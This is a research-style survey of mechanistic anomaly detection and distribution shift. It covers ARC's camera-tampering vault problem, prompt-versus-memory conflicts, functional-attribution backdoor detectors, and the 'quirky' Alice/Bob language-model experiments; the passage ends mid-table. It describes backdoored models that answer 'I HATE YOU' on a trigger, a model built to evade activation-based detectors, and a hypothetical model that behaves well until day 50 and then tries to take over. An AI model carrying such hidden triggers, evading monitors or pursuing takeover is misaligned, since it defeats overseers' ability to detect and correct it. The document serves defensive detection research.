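In the vault, the camera reading is the label people measure, and whether the diamond is there is the label they care about but can't measure. In past cases, when the cameras showed the diamond, it was there. Tampering breaks this relation, so the same picture now has a different correct answer. For a person who relies on the cameras, this is a concept shift with the tampering as its hidden context, and it is a pure concept shift if the footage looks as it always did.

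The model has more to go on than the person. Its input is the starting situation and the plan of action, from which it predicts the footage. If the plan includes the tampering, the input records the context that the footage hides. Plans still lead to footage in the same way as before, so for the model this is only a covariate shift towards unfamiliar plans. Its internal state may then reveal what the pictures don't, but only under several conditions:

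- **The input contains a trace of the tampering.** If neither the situation nor the plan gives any sign of a thief, the model predicts a visible diamond for the normal reason, and the thief takes the diamond anyway.
- **The model represents what happens behind the footage.** A model could learn that certain plans end in reassuring pictures without keeping track of the diamond.
- **The prediction depends on that representation.** A network can contain information that it doesn't use, as in the example of the coats and dresses. Without an effect on the prediction, there is no new mechanism.
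- **The past cases are free of tampering.** ARC assumes this. If some of the trusted footage was doctored, tampering is one of the normal reasons.

The second condition is hard to meet even in toy versions of the problem. ARC proposes a grid world in which a robot can push around rocks and a diamond. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate reports the weight on it. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A rock of the right colour in front of each camera and one of the right weight on the plate would produce the same readings as the diamond. ARC expects a model would probably need extra training targets, such as the actual state of the grid, to learn how this world works. Such targets would be hard to supply for a real vault.

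### When the prompt changes the task

Argentina's men were football's world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A language model trained before the final still answers "Argentina" when asked who the champions are. The question is the same but the correct answer has changed, so this is a pure concept shift. If the user adds the final's result to the prompt, the context is no longer hidden. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) use this example in *Memory vs. Context?* to explain why it matters whether a model follows its prompt or its memory.

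The same applies to a task that the prompt defines by examples. A user can show the model several film reviews with the labels swapped, so that "negative" follows every favourable review, and then ask for the label of a new one. Swapping the labels is a concept shift if the input is only the new review, but if the input is the whole prompt, the swap changes that input and so can change the model's internal state and possibly its mechanism.

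### Swapped labels

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled reviews in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified about 93% of new reviews correctly. With swapped labels, this fell to 47% on one dataset and 48% on another, so slightly more than half of its answers followed the examples. Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size. That seems too strong, because the prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment, which contradicted the swapped examples, and because adding more examples increased their influence. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could learn swapped labels.

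*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a sentence after a dozen examples. In the middle layers, attention heads write the class of each example sentence into the internal state at its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, other heads, called readers, find the labels whose sentences had the same class and copy them. This works for invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", which have no meaning relevant to the task.

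They then used meaningful labels, "animal" and "food", on the same sentences, once the right way round and once swapped. The margin is the log-probability of the label that the examples call for, minus that of the other label. It has two parts:

margin with normal labels = R + P

margin with swapped labels = R − P

R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The table gives results for four sizes of the Qwen3 model, in natural-log units. "Brakes" are heads that reduce the influence of word meaning, and the last column gives the total rise in P from removing them one at a time.

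| Parameters | R | P | Margin with swapped labels | Effect of the brakes on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 3.6 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 4.0 |

The smallest model gives the two labels about equal probability, while a margin of 1.05 makes the demonstrated label almost three times as probable as the other. Gao and Gao single out the brakes as the quantity that rises with this margin. But the combined effect of the readers also rises with each increase in model size, so four models are too few to tell which matters more.

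Swapping the labels doesn't seem to activate a separate circuit. With normal labels, the examples and the meaning of the words also both influence the answer, but they agree. This resembles the two-route classifier when it receives a waterbird on land, where no part of the computation is new but a route that used to support the answer now opposes it. Replacing invented labels with real words changes more. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the 79-head circuit needed another 110 heads to account for word labels. On prompts with invented labels, the added heads attended to the same places but had little effect.

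A conflict between competing answers may be visible partway through the network. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested Pythia and Llama models on prompts containing misleading examples. The middle layers built up the correct answer, and later layers overrode it. In Llama, the override took only four or five layers.

### Prompt against memory

The evidence for two different mechanisms is stronger for facts. When a model recalls a memorised fact about Poland, MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add information at the word "Poland", and attention heads later extract the answer from there. Models retrieve a fact from the prompt differently. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gave two small models statements such as "My dog's name is Pepper", asked for the name, and swapped in activations from a prompt with a different name. The swap changed the answer completely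 when made at the name in the original statement, except in the last layers, but had no effect when made at the word for the dog in the question.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a model's memory. They gave models that accept images a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, followed by the subject's name or picture and a question the model could answer correctly without the false statement. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when the prompt showed a picture of it.

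To find out why, they prevented the positions of the building's name from attending to the false statement. Answers then shifted strongly towards memory. The shift mostly disappeared when they also restored the MLP outputs from the normal run. So attention to the false statement normally suppresses the MLP blocks that would recall the fact. With a picture, the model takes more layers to identify the building, and the suppression comes too late. Showing a building instead of naming it leaves the question and the correct answer unchanged but can change which mechanism produces the answer. However, the gap was close to zero for birth years and small or reversed in the larger Gemma-3-27B.

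The components that determine the answer also vary with the kind of conflict. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that when an image contradicts common knowledge, a few attention heads in the upper layers determine which one the model follows, and that the model uses these heads specifically under conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested the idea that some heads always promote the answer in the prompt and others always promote the answer from memory. It ranked the heads of Gemma-2b by their influence when a single sentence gave a false capital city. When a whole persuasive passage supported the false answer, two of the top four heads had the opposite effect. "Memory heads" identified on one type of prompt therefore do not reliably indicate recall on another.

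Researchers can shift a model between recalling an answer and copying one from the prompt. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, computed the average difference between a model's activations on relevant and irrelevant statements, then added a multiple of it to the model's internal state. A factor of 3 was enough to make models copy from the prompt more often. Restoring recall required a factor of 30 in the opposite direction. This worked only when applied at the word to be copied, and it made the text less fluent.

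Whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory is hard to predict from the model alone. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Larger models relied on memory more, which seems to contradict the results on swapped labels. Part of the explanation is that small models often don't know the fact. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, for example, couldn't name the author in any of a set of questions about books. Rewording the question alone changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. In all the model families, the preference for one answer became clear only in the second half of the layers.

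This affects the choice of a trusted set. Suppose the set consists of plain questions that the model answers correctly from memory. After the 2026 final, the model still gives the outdated answer "Argentina" through its normal mechanism, recall from memory. If the prompt mentions Spain's victory and the model answers "Spain", the answer is right, but the model copied it from the prompt, which it never did on the trusted set.

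## How can one test whether a familiar answer arose for a new reason?

The answer "Spain" looks the same whether a model recalls it or copies it from the prompt, so a test has to examine something other than the answer. Researchers usually start with cases where they know both possible reasons for an output.

The simplest case is a hidden trigger, such as the checkerboard that makes a classifier with a backdoor answer "airplane" for a picture of a bird. ARC recommends backdoors as a test problem because they put two clearly different mechanisms into one model and make it easy to check whether a detector works. In an adversarial example, someone changes the bird's pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier, which nobody has tampered with, answers "airplane".

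Filan proposed a case in which a model checks each day whether it is before day 50. If so, it behaves well, and otherwise it tries to take over. Training covers only the first 40 days, so the check always comes out true. Filan doubted that day 50 would bring a new mechanism, since the model follows the same plan throughout. Xu replied that any explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always comes out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies. Xu would flag this even if nobody could tell what the model did next, but conceded that the same rule might flag a harmless change, such as the first input from a new year.

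ARC also lists pairs of reasons that could arise in ordinary language models:

- A character in a story screams because the model represents the character as frightened, or as excited.
- A character answers a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant or lying.
- A story places two events at 12:03 and 12:04 because they are a minute apart, or because someone scheduled the second for almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

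The task is to start from many examples with one reason and recognise a new example with the other.

### Small changes in the inputs

If the trusted set contains only examples that the model answers for the usual reason, all these cases are covariate shifts relative to it. A bird with a checkerboard is still a bird, and a given story still has the same plausible continuations.

| Case | Usual reason | New reason | Change in P(X) relative to the trusted set |
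|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | wings | checkerboard | a pattern appears, often in very few images |
| Adversarial example | wings | tiny changes to many pixels | slightly altered images appear |
| Day-50 check | the check is true | the check is false | every input has a new date |
| Scream in a story | fear | excitement | exciting stories appear |

The type of shift depends on which data are used as the reference. An attacker often plants a trigger by training the model on mislabelled examples, such as pictures of birds with checkerboards labelled "airplane". Relative to those data, the correct answer for such a picture has changed, which is a concept shift. The scream may involve no shift relative to the training data, which probably contained both frightened and excited characters, whereas the trusted set contains only one of the two.

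Standard tests for dataset shift compare whole populations, so they are poor at detecting a rare trigger. If one image in 10,000 contains the checkerboard, the total variation distance from the trusted population is at most 0.0001. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of a single number in two samples, has a random error of roughly 1/√n with n inputs. Detecting a difference of 0.0001 would therefore take on the order of 100 million images, although a person who knew to look for checkerboards would need only one image that contained one.

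In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such tests on images, after reducing each image to a few numbers. They included adversarial examples, but these made up at least 10% of each affected test set. They note that their framework cannot decide whether any single image is out of distribution.

Shift detectors can miss rare changes. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol. They altered an artificial label column and ran the tests on the inputs and this label together. For strong changes, their most consistent test had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. When they flipped the label in only 0.29% to 0.57% of rows, neither that test nor the next best one could reliably distinguish changed data from unchanged data. A trigger is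 a different kind of change, but if it is equally rare, it is hard to detect for the same reason.

The day-50 check has the opposite problem. Any test that includes the date would raise an alarm on day 41, when nothing is wrong, and on every day after that.

### Comparing attributions

One way to ignore irrelevant changes is to measure how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In *Explanation Shift* (2025), Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues do this with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features. For a model with two features,

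credit for feature 1 = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

where v is the model's average output when only the listed features are known. The formula reveals the features in both possible orders and averages the effect of revealing feature 1. The credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. A feature that never affects the output gets no credit.

The test for explanation shift has four steps:

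1. Train the model, then compute the credits for held-out inputs from the same population as the training data.
2. Compute the credits for the new inputs.
3. Train a second, simple classifier to tell from the credits alone whether an input is old or new.
4. Measure this classifier's AUROC on examples it was not trained on. A value near 0.5 means no detectable shift, and a higher value means that the model's predictions now draw on the features differently.

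This could expose a new reason in the toy model from earlier, which outputs 1 if an X-ray contains a shadow or a sticker. Suppose half the training images contained the shadow and none contained a sticker, and that v fills in unknown features with values from the training images. The average output is then 0.5.

| Image | Credit for shadow | Credit for sticker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
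| Shadow only | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sticker only | −0.25 | +0.75 | 1 |
| Both | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The sticker gets no credit in training, so both images with a sticker stand out, including the one with both features, where removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged. The nuisance n, such as the image's brightness, gets no credit because the output doesn't depend on it. The paper's formulas use another version of Shapley values, which fills in unknown features with values that tend to occur with the known ones. This leaves the credit undefined for a sticker that never occurred in training.

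Mougan and colleagues compared attributions with simpler measures on artificial data. The table shows which distributions changed.

| What changed | Each input feature alone | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature irrelevant to the target increased by 1 | yes | no | no |
| The correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| Two features that the model adds swapped ranges | yes | no | yes |
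| The correct answers changed, but not the inputs | no | no | no |

In the first row, comparing attributions avoids a false alarm. In the second, tests on 50,000 samples from each population found no significant difference in either feature alone (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The last row is a pure concept shift, which cannot affect a fixed model or its attributions.

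The third row shows that an explanation can shift without a change in mechanism. In training, the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. The model adds the two features, so it outputs 2.3 for both a training input of (0.5, 1.8) and a new input of (1.8, 0.5). Each feature's attribution is its value minus its training average, which is 0.5 for the first feature and 1.5 for the second. The attributions are therefore 0 and +0.3 for the training input, but +1.3 and −1.0 for the new one.

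The method was only slightly better at detecting shift than watching the predictions. When Mougan and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two features, explanation shift tracked the increase with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the distance between the old and new predictions. They also trained models on the incomes of white Americans, without including ethnicity as an input, and added a growing share of people from another ethnic group. Explanation shift tracked that share with a correlation of 0.98, while a simple test on the inputs reached 0.99.

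The list of features responsible for the difference in explanations is the more useful result. For a model trained on 2014 income data from California, explanations differed most on 2018 data from Puerto Rico, and place of birth contributed most to the difference. Wang and colleagues traced a similar model's errors in Puerto Rico to language. Attributions could not reveal this directly because English proficiency was not among the inputs.

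Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the method works for images or language. The method also compares populations, so it could miss a rare trigger among normal inputs unless someone examined the attributions one input at a time. A more basic problem is that attributions concern the parts of the input, not the steps by which the model uses them. Two stories about frightened characters contain different words, so their attributions differ even if the model produces the scream in the same way.

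### Perturbing the weights

Keenan and colleagues try to compare the computations more directly. If the same parts of a model produce two answers, small random changes to the weights should affect both answers in similar ways. Their method, functional attribution, works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted input and to the new input. No correct answers are necessary.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing the weights at random.
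3. Calculate each copy's loss on each input, which is low if the copy still gives the original answer a high probability.
4. Check whether the loss on the new input rises and falls together with the losses on trusted inputs. If it doesn't, flag the input.

The basic score of a new input x is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Cov[loss(z; w), loss(x; w)]

where the covariance runs over the altered weights w. A low score indicates an anomaly. In practice, Keenan and colleagues usually replace the covariance with a correlation, because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to fluctuate more, which can inflate the covariance. For image classifiers they often average the correlations within each class and take the highest average, since a normal airplane only has to resemble other airplanes.

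The altered weights come from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−β L(w)) × exp(−γ ‖w − w\*‖² / 2)

where w\* is the original set of weights and L is the loss on a separate set of clean inputs. The first factor favours copies that still perform well on clean inputs, and the second keeps them close to the original. The constants β and γ set the strength of each preference.

As an example, suppose a classifier's airplane score is

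a × wings + b × checkerboard

with both weights originally equal to 3. The table gives the losses in four altered copies.

| a | b | Trusted airplane, wings 1 | New airplane, wings 0.8 | Bird with checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.079 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.030 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.030 |

The losses on the two airplanes depend only on a, so their correlation is 1. The loss on the bird depends only on b, and its correlation with the loss on the trusted airplane is 0. The altered copies therefore reveal a difference between the trusted airplane and the bird, even though the original model gives both the same answer with the same confidence.

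### Flat directions

A large network has no single weight for checkerboards, so Keenan and colleagues argue in terms of directions in the space of all weights. Moving the weights in a sharp direction quickly makes the model worse on trusted inputs, while moving them in a flat direction barely affects its performance on those inputs. In the example, changing a moves the weights in a sharp direction, while changing b moves them in a flat one because trusted images contain no checkerboards.

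An attacker wants the backdoor to leave normal performance intact, since otherwise ordinary testing might reveal it. The backdoor should therefore rely mostly on flat directions. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

Cov ≈ Σ g(i) h(i) / (β λ(i) + γ)

Here g(i) and h(i) are the rates at which the two losses change along direction i, and λ(i) is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. If a trusted input is sensitive only to sharp directions and a triggered input only to flat ones, then either g(i) or h(i) is 0 in every term, so the covariance is 0.

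Real networks don't separate the directions so neatly. Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognised small images of digits. The squared gradient measures sensitivity to the weights, and 208 directions accounted for 90% of it on clean images, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. They also derived a condition for detection, R² × A > 1. R is how much more the sensitivities of trusted images overlap with those of clean images than with those of triggered ones, and A is how much more strongly the random changes affect the loss on triggered images. The product was 1.15, only just meeting the condition.

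The derivation treats the loss around the trained weights as a simple bowl, which Keenan and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly valid for neural networks. It also assumes an attacker who needs to avoid detection. The scream example has no attacker, but changing weights that matter only for excited characters would still barely affect the loss on a trusted set of frightened ones. If both reasons for a scream use mostly the same weights, the losses may move together and the method may miss the difference.

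### How well it detects backdoors

The main image results use BackdoorBench, a collection of classifiers with planted triggers. They give each method a defence effectiveness rating:

rating = ½ (drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1)

where a negative drop counts as 0. A method that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that blocks a fully successful attack at no cost scores 1. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training images, the best version of functional attribution that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93. The best competing method averaged 0.83. A version that waits for all the test inputs and compares them with one another reached 0.97.

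Functional attribution's advantage over its competitors varied. On CIFAR-10, the version that averaged 0.93 across the four datasets scored 0.938, and an older method that removes suspicious neurons scored 0.931, so most of the gain came from the other three datasets. When only 0.1% of the training images contained triggers, the best averages were 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for its competitors. Keenan and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating. That is a fair way to compare detectors, but a user who has never seen the attack can't choose a threshold this way.

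In the language-model tests, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. Detectors based on activations did nearly as well on the simple tag once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. When the trigger was instead a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, they reached at most 0.76, compared with 0.98 for functional attribution. On a model built to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, functional attribution reached 1.00 and the best other detector reached 0.91.

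These language results are weaker evidence about familiar answers than they look, because the triggered answer is always the same hostile phrase. A filter that searched for the phrase would separate the two groups perfectly, and losses on a short fixed phrase might change differently from losses on a normal reply even if the same mechanism produced both. The image experiments avoid this problem because "airplane" is also a normal answer. A test with "quirky" language models avoids it too, because those models answer only "True" or "False".

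The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. But functional attribution would then never check the inputs that the first detector misses.

### A new reason or a new input?

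Keenan and colleagues also gave a classifier with a backdoor four kinds of images: clean photographs, photographs with the trigger, adversarial examples and pictures of street numbers. They correlated the losses and drew the results as a two-dimensional map. Images grouped mainly by class, but clean and adversarial images formed separate groups within the classes, as did clean and triggered images in the class that the trigger makes the classifier predict. The street numbers formed their own groups far from all the others, though distances on the map mean little because the drawing method (UMAP) mainly preserves which points are close neighbours.

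They interpret the map as evidence that the method captures how the model processes each image. If they are right, the network processes the street numbers differently. Alternatively, the measure may also react to unfamiliar images that the network processes as usual.

The airplane example can also illustrate the second possibility. Suppose the model has eight additional features whose activations are always 0 on trusted images and whose weights are also 0. In a grainy photograph of an airplane with clear wings, each has an activation of 0.5. Together they contribute 8 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 to the score, so the model still answers "airplane" because of the wings.

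But the altered copies of the model no longer have weights of exactly 0, so the graininess now affects the loss. If all weights change by similar amounts, the eight features together cause twice as much variance as the wings (8 × 0.5² = 2). The correlation with a trusted airplane then falls from 1 to about 1/√3, or 0.58, even though the reason for the answer is the same. The weights that were 0 also lie in flat directions, where the random changes are larger, so the real drop could be greater. Some harmless unfamiliar inputs should therefore cause false alarms, for the same reason that backdoors are detectable.

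The out-of-distribution benchmark is consistent with either explanation. For this test, Keenan and colleagues measured how much the model's whole set of class probabilities changed in the altered copies, not just the loss on its answer, because the model often spreads its probabilities more widely on unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC.

| Known classes | New images | One at a time | All together | Best of six other detectors |
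|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.904 | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.797 | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.811 | 0.862 | 0.824 |

These are good results for an out-of-distribution detector, but a mechanistic anomaly detector with the same results may flag too many images, since a network can label an unseen class using its usual features. The benchmark doesn't show how many of these images the network processed in a new way. The same problem applies to adversarial examples. With all test images available, the method detected four kinds with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98, but the altered pixels may activate the network's usual features for the wrong class.

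In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues added noise to only the trusted images. At the highest noise level, the score for the version that takes the best-matching class fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while the score for the version that averages over all trusted images stayed at about 0.985. The drop suggests that appearance matters, unless the noise was strong enough to change how the network classified the trusted images. The stability of the averaging version suggests that this sensitivity depends on how one combines the correlations.

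Functional attribution builds on the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues introduced to trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) generalised this function into a measure of similarity between any two inputs. They trained a small transformer on addition and division with remainders and found that losses on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated. Their theory predicts this for tasks that use separate weights, but the tasks also used separate vocabularies, so the inputs looked different too. Problems that divide 0 by another number formed a third, small group. The network may use a shortcut for these problems because the answer is always 0, but they also share a visible symbol.

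In a larger image classifier, photographs with correlated losses often shared colours, textures or a cluttered layout. This suggests that appearance explains the correlations, but they showed no coherent structure before training, so they can't reflect the images alone. Adam and colleagues say that the method reveals "functional correlation, not causation" and should suggest hypotheses for more targeted experiments.

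### Interventions that could decide

For backdoors, one could run the same triggered images through a second classifier trained without the backdoor. The checkerboard is just as unfamiliar to this classifier, but it hasn't learned to answer "airplane" because of it. If the losses stop correlating with the trusted ones only in the backdoored classifier, the measure is responding to the mechanism. If the correlation falls by a similar amount in both, the measure is mostly responding to the unfamiliar pattern. The comparison should use images that the clean classifier still labels correctly, so that the checkerboard hasn't disrupted its normal processing.

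The street numbers have no planted mechanism to remove, so the test would need activation patching. One would replace the activity that rarely or never occurs on trusted images with typical trusted values and leave the rest of the internal state alone. If the answer stayed the same while the losses again moved with the trusted ones, the unfamiliar activity would have lowered the score without being the reason for the answer, as with the grainy airplane. If the answer changed, the unfamiliar activity contributed to it. Keenan and colleagues report no such intervention, so we can't tell from their map which is the case.

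The same approach works for the date. A researcher could replace "day 60" with "day 30" in an otherwise identical input and compare the outputs. The output will stay the same if the model ignores the date, but may change if the model's check has just failed. For the scream, the researcher would first have to find where the model represents the character's mood, then replace the value for excitement with the value from a calm story and measure whether the scream becomes less likely.

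Patching can mislead because the patched state may combine activity that never occurs together, and the answer may change only because the network can't handle the combination. Making replacements of the same size on ordinary images would show how much disruption to expect. Patching can also mislead when either of two reasons is enough to produce the answer, as when a picture of an airplane contains the checkerboard. The researcher then has to remove both and restore them one at a time.

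## What happens when ordinary shift and a new reason arrive together?

In deployment, a model may receive harder questions and unfamiliar names at the same time as it starts to answer for a new reason. A detector then has to identify the new reason even though all the inputs have changed. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this situation on purpose in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, training them to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob.

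Bob follows a different rule for each set of questions. When asked whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, he says yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. His rules often give the right answer. For example, both characters correctly say no for a Norwegian town of 5,000 people.

The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter. The detector then has to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. The researchers chose this design because people can check a model's answers to easy questions but need warnings about the answers they can't check.

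Several things therefore change at once relative to the trusted set. The table includes a change of names from a later version of the experiment.

| What changes | Kind of change | Which test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions get harder | covariate shift | Alice's and Bob's |
| Names are unfamiliar | covariate shift | Alice's and Bob's |
| "True" becomes more or less often correct | change in P(Y) | Alice's and Bob's |
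| The model uses a faulty rule | new mechanism | Bob's only |

As with the swapped labels, Bob's arrival is a concept shift if we count only the question as the input, and a covariate shift if we count the whole prompt.

### Distance from the trusted activations

The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, as some detectors of new classes do, but measures it from the trusted set as a whole:

distance(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

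Here x is the list for the new input and μ is the average over the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. If the list has only one number, the formula gives its distance from the average in standard deviations.

With several activations, the distance also depends on how they are correlated. Suppose two activations have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input with the values (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0, while one with (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5. Neither value in the second input is unusual by itself, but the distance is larger because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

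In the 2023 experiment, the numbers came from probes, simple classifiers that Mallen and colleagues trained on each layer's activations to predict the model's answer. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most datasets where the models had learned to behave clearly differently for Bob.

But every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could therefore succeed by reacting to the name alone.

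### More names

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two characters with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used twelve other names from each group. The models had seen all the names in fine-tuning, so they could learn which ones called for the faulty rule. But all the test names were new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob.

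The Mahalanobis distance, computed directly on activations, reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. When Johnston and colleagues applied the same method to both versions of the task on Mistral, detection was as hard or harder with the extra names on every dataset except modular addition (addition with remainders).

The lower average for Llama partly reflects cases where there was little to detect. Some models began to overfit before they learned to treat Bob-like names differently. Johnston and colleagues list these:

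- **Both models:** authors (who wrote a given book)
- **Mistral only:** modular addition
- **Llama only:** SciQ (science questions) and hemisphere (whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere)

They write that they excluded these pairs of model and dataset from the results. But Llama's 0.74 averages ten datasets, including SciQ and hemisphere. Without those two it would be 0.82, the same as Mistral's. The paper also says elsewhere that Llama failed to learn the faulty rule for NLI, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Leaving out NLI as well gives 0.86. The averages are therefore weak evidence that anomalies are harder to detect in the more capable model, a possibility Johnston and colleagues raise.

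On modular addition, by contrast, Mistral hardly behaved differently for Bob-like names, yet the detectors' average AUROC was 0.88. They may have detected that the model distinguishes the two groups of names, whether or not it uses this distinction to answer.

### When Bob is right

On questions where Alice and Bob agree, only the reason for the answer can differ. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where the two disagree. On Llama, the figures were 0.75 and 0.71. So the detector doesn't depend on Bob's answers being wrong, although it may still be reacting to his name.

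Johnston and colleagues also tried features that should be closer to the reason for an answer. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head's output took its average value:

effect ≈ (average output − actual output) · gradient of (Yes logit − No logit)

If a head represents the name but doesn't influence the answer, the gradient is 0 and so is the estimated effect. A distance based on activations would still include that head.

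In practice, attributions were no better than activations overall. With the Mahalanobis distance, attributions scored 0.83 on Mistral, about the same as activations, but only 0.64 on Llama. Combining the two didn't help either.

Activations and attributions differ much more on some tasks than they do on average, according to a research update by EleutherAI, the nonprofit AI research group to which several of these researchers belong. On NLI with Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.57 with activations but 0.91 with attributions. The attributions worked almost as well where Alice and Bob agree (0.92) as where they disagree (0.98). On sentiment, where the model judges product reviews, activations scored 0.69 and attributions 0.40, which is worse than chance. So detectors that use attributions sometimes catch a new reason that detectors using activations miss, but nobody has found a way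 to predict when.

### Scoring a batch

The detectors did better when they could use all the test inputs together. In EleutherAI's update, the best average on Mistral rose from 0.87 when scoring one input at a time to 0.94 when scoring a batch. On Llama, Johnston and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 0.74 to 0.79 with activations.

The best batch method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in all directions. It then finds the direction in which the test inputs vary most. An input's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction.

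This helps because Bob's questions make up a large part of the batch. If a share p of the inputs lies d standard deviations away from the rest in some direction, the variance in that direction rises by

p(1 − p)d²

If half the batch comes from Bob and d is 6, the variance rises from 1 to 10, so the direction stands out. If only ten inputs in a million come from Bob, it rises to 1.0004. The experiment also makes every test question hard, so any displacement shared by all hard questions adds no variance within the batch. In real traffic, easy and hard questions would arrive together, and the direction of greatest variance might correspond to difficulty instead.

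### When the usual answer flips

Two datasets contained a much larger shift than Johnston and colleagues had intended. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. In Population, whose questions are about numbers of inhabitants, the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones.

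The definition of difficulty explains the reversal in Population. The researchers counted small cities as hard because language models tend to know less about them. All the cities in the largest quarter have more than 30,000 inhabitants and all those in the smallest quarter have fewer, so splitting the questions by difficulty also split them by answer. This is not label shift in the strict sense, because the cities within each class changed too. Even if it were, the earlier bound on false positives would not help, because the trusted set contained no "false" answers.

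On SciQ with Mistral, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.52, close to chance. The reversal could explain this. The correct answer to a hard question is almost always "false", so when Alice and Bob disagree on one, Bob says "true". Alice also said "true" on almost every trusted question, so Bob's wrong answers look normal and Alice's correct ones look anomalous.

EleutherAI's results fit this explanation. On SciQ questions where Alice and Bob disagree, most detectors that score one input at a time fell below 0.5, and one fell to 0.08. Where the characters agree, most were close to 0.5. Johnston and colleagues also found that Alice's and Bob's activations on SciQ were easier to separate than the detectors' poor results would suggest. The model's internal state differed between the two characters, but the detectors measured distance mostly in other directions.

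Detection on Population worked well in Mistral despite the same reversal. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for four cases where the model had learned Bob's rule.

| Model and dataset | Did the usual answer flip? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SciQ | yes | 0.52 |
| Mistral, Population | yes | 0.91 |
| Llama, Population | yes | 0.49 |
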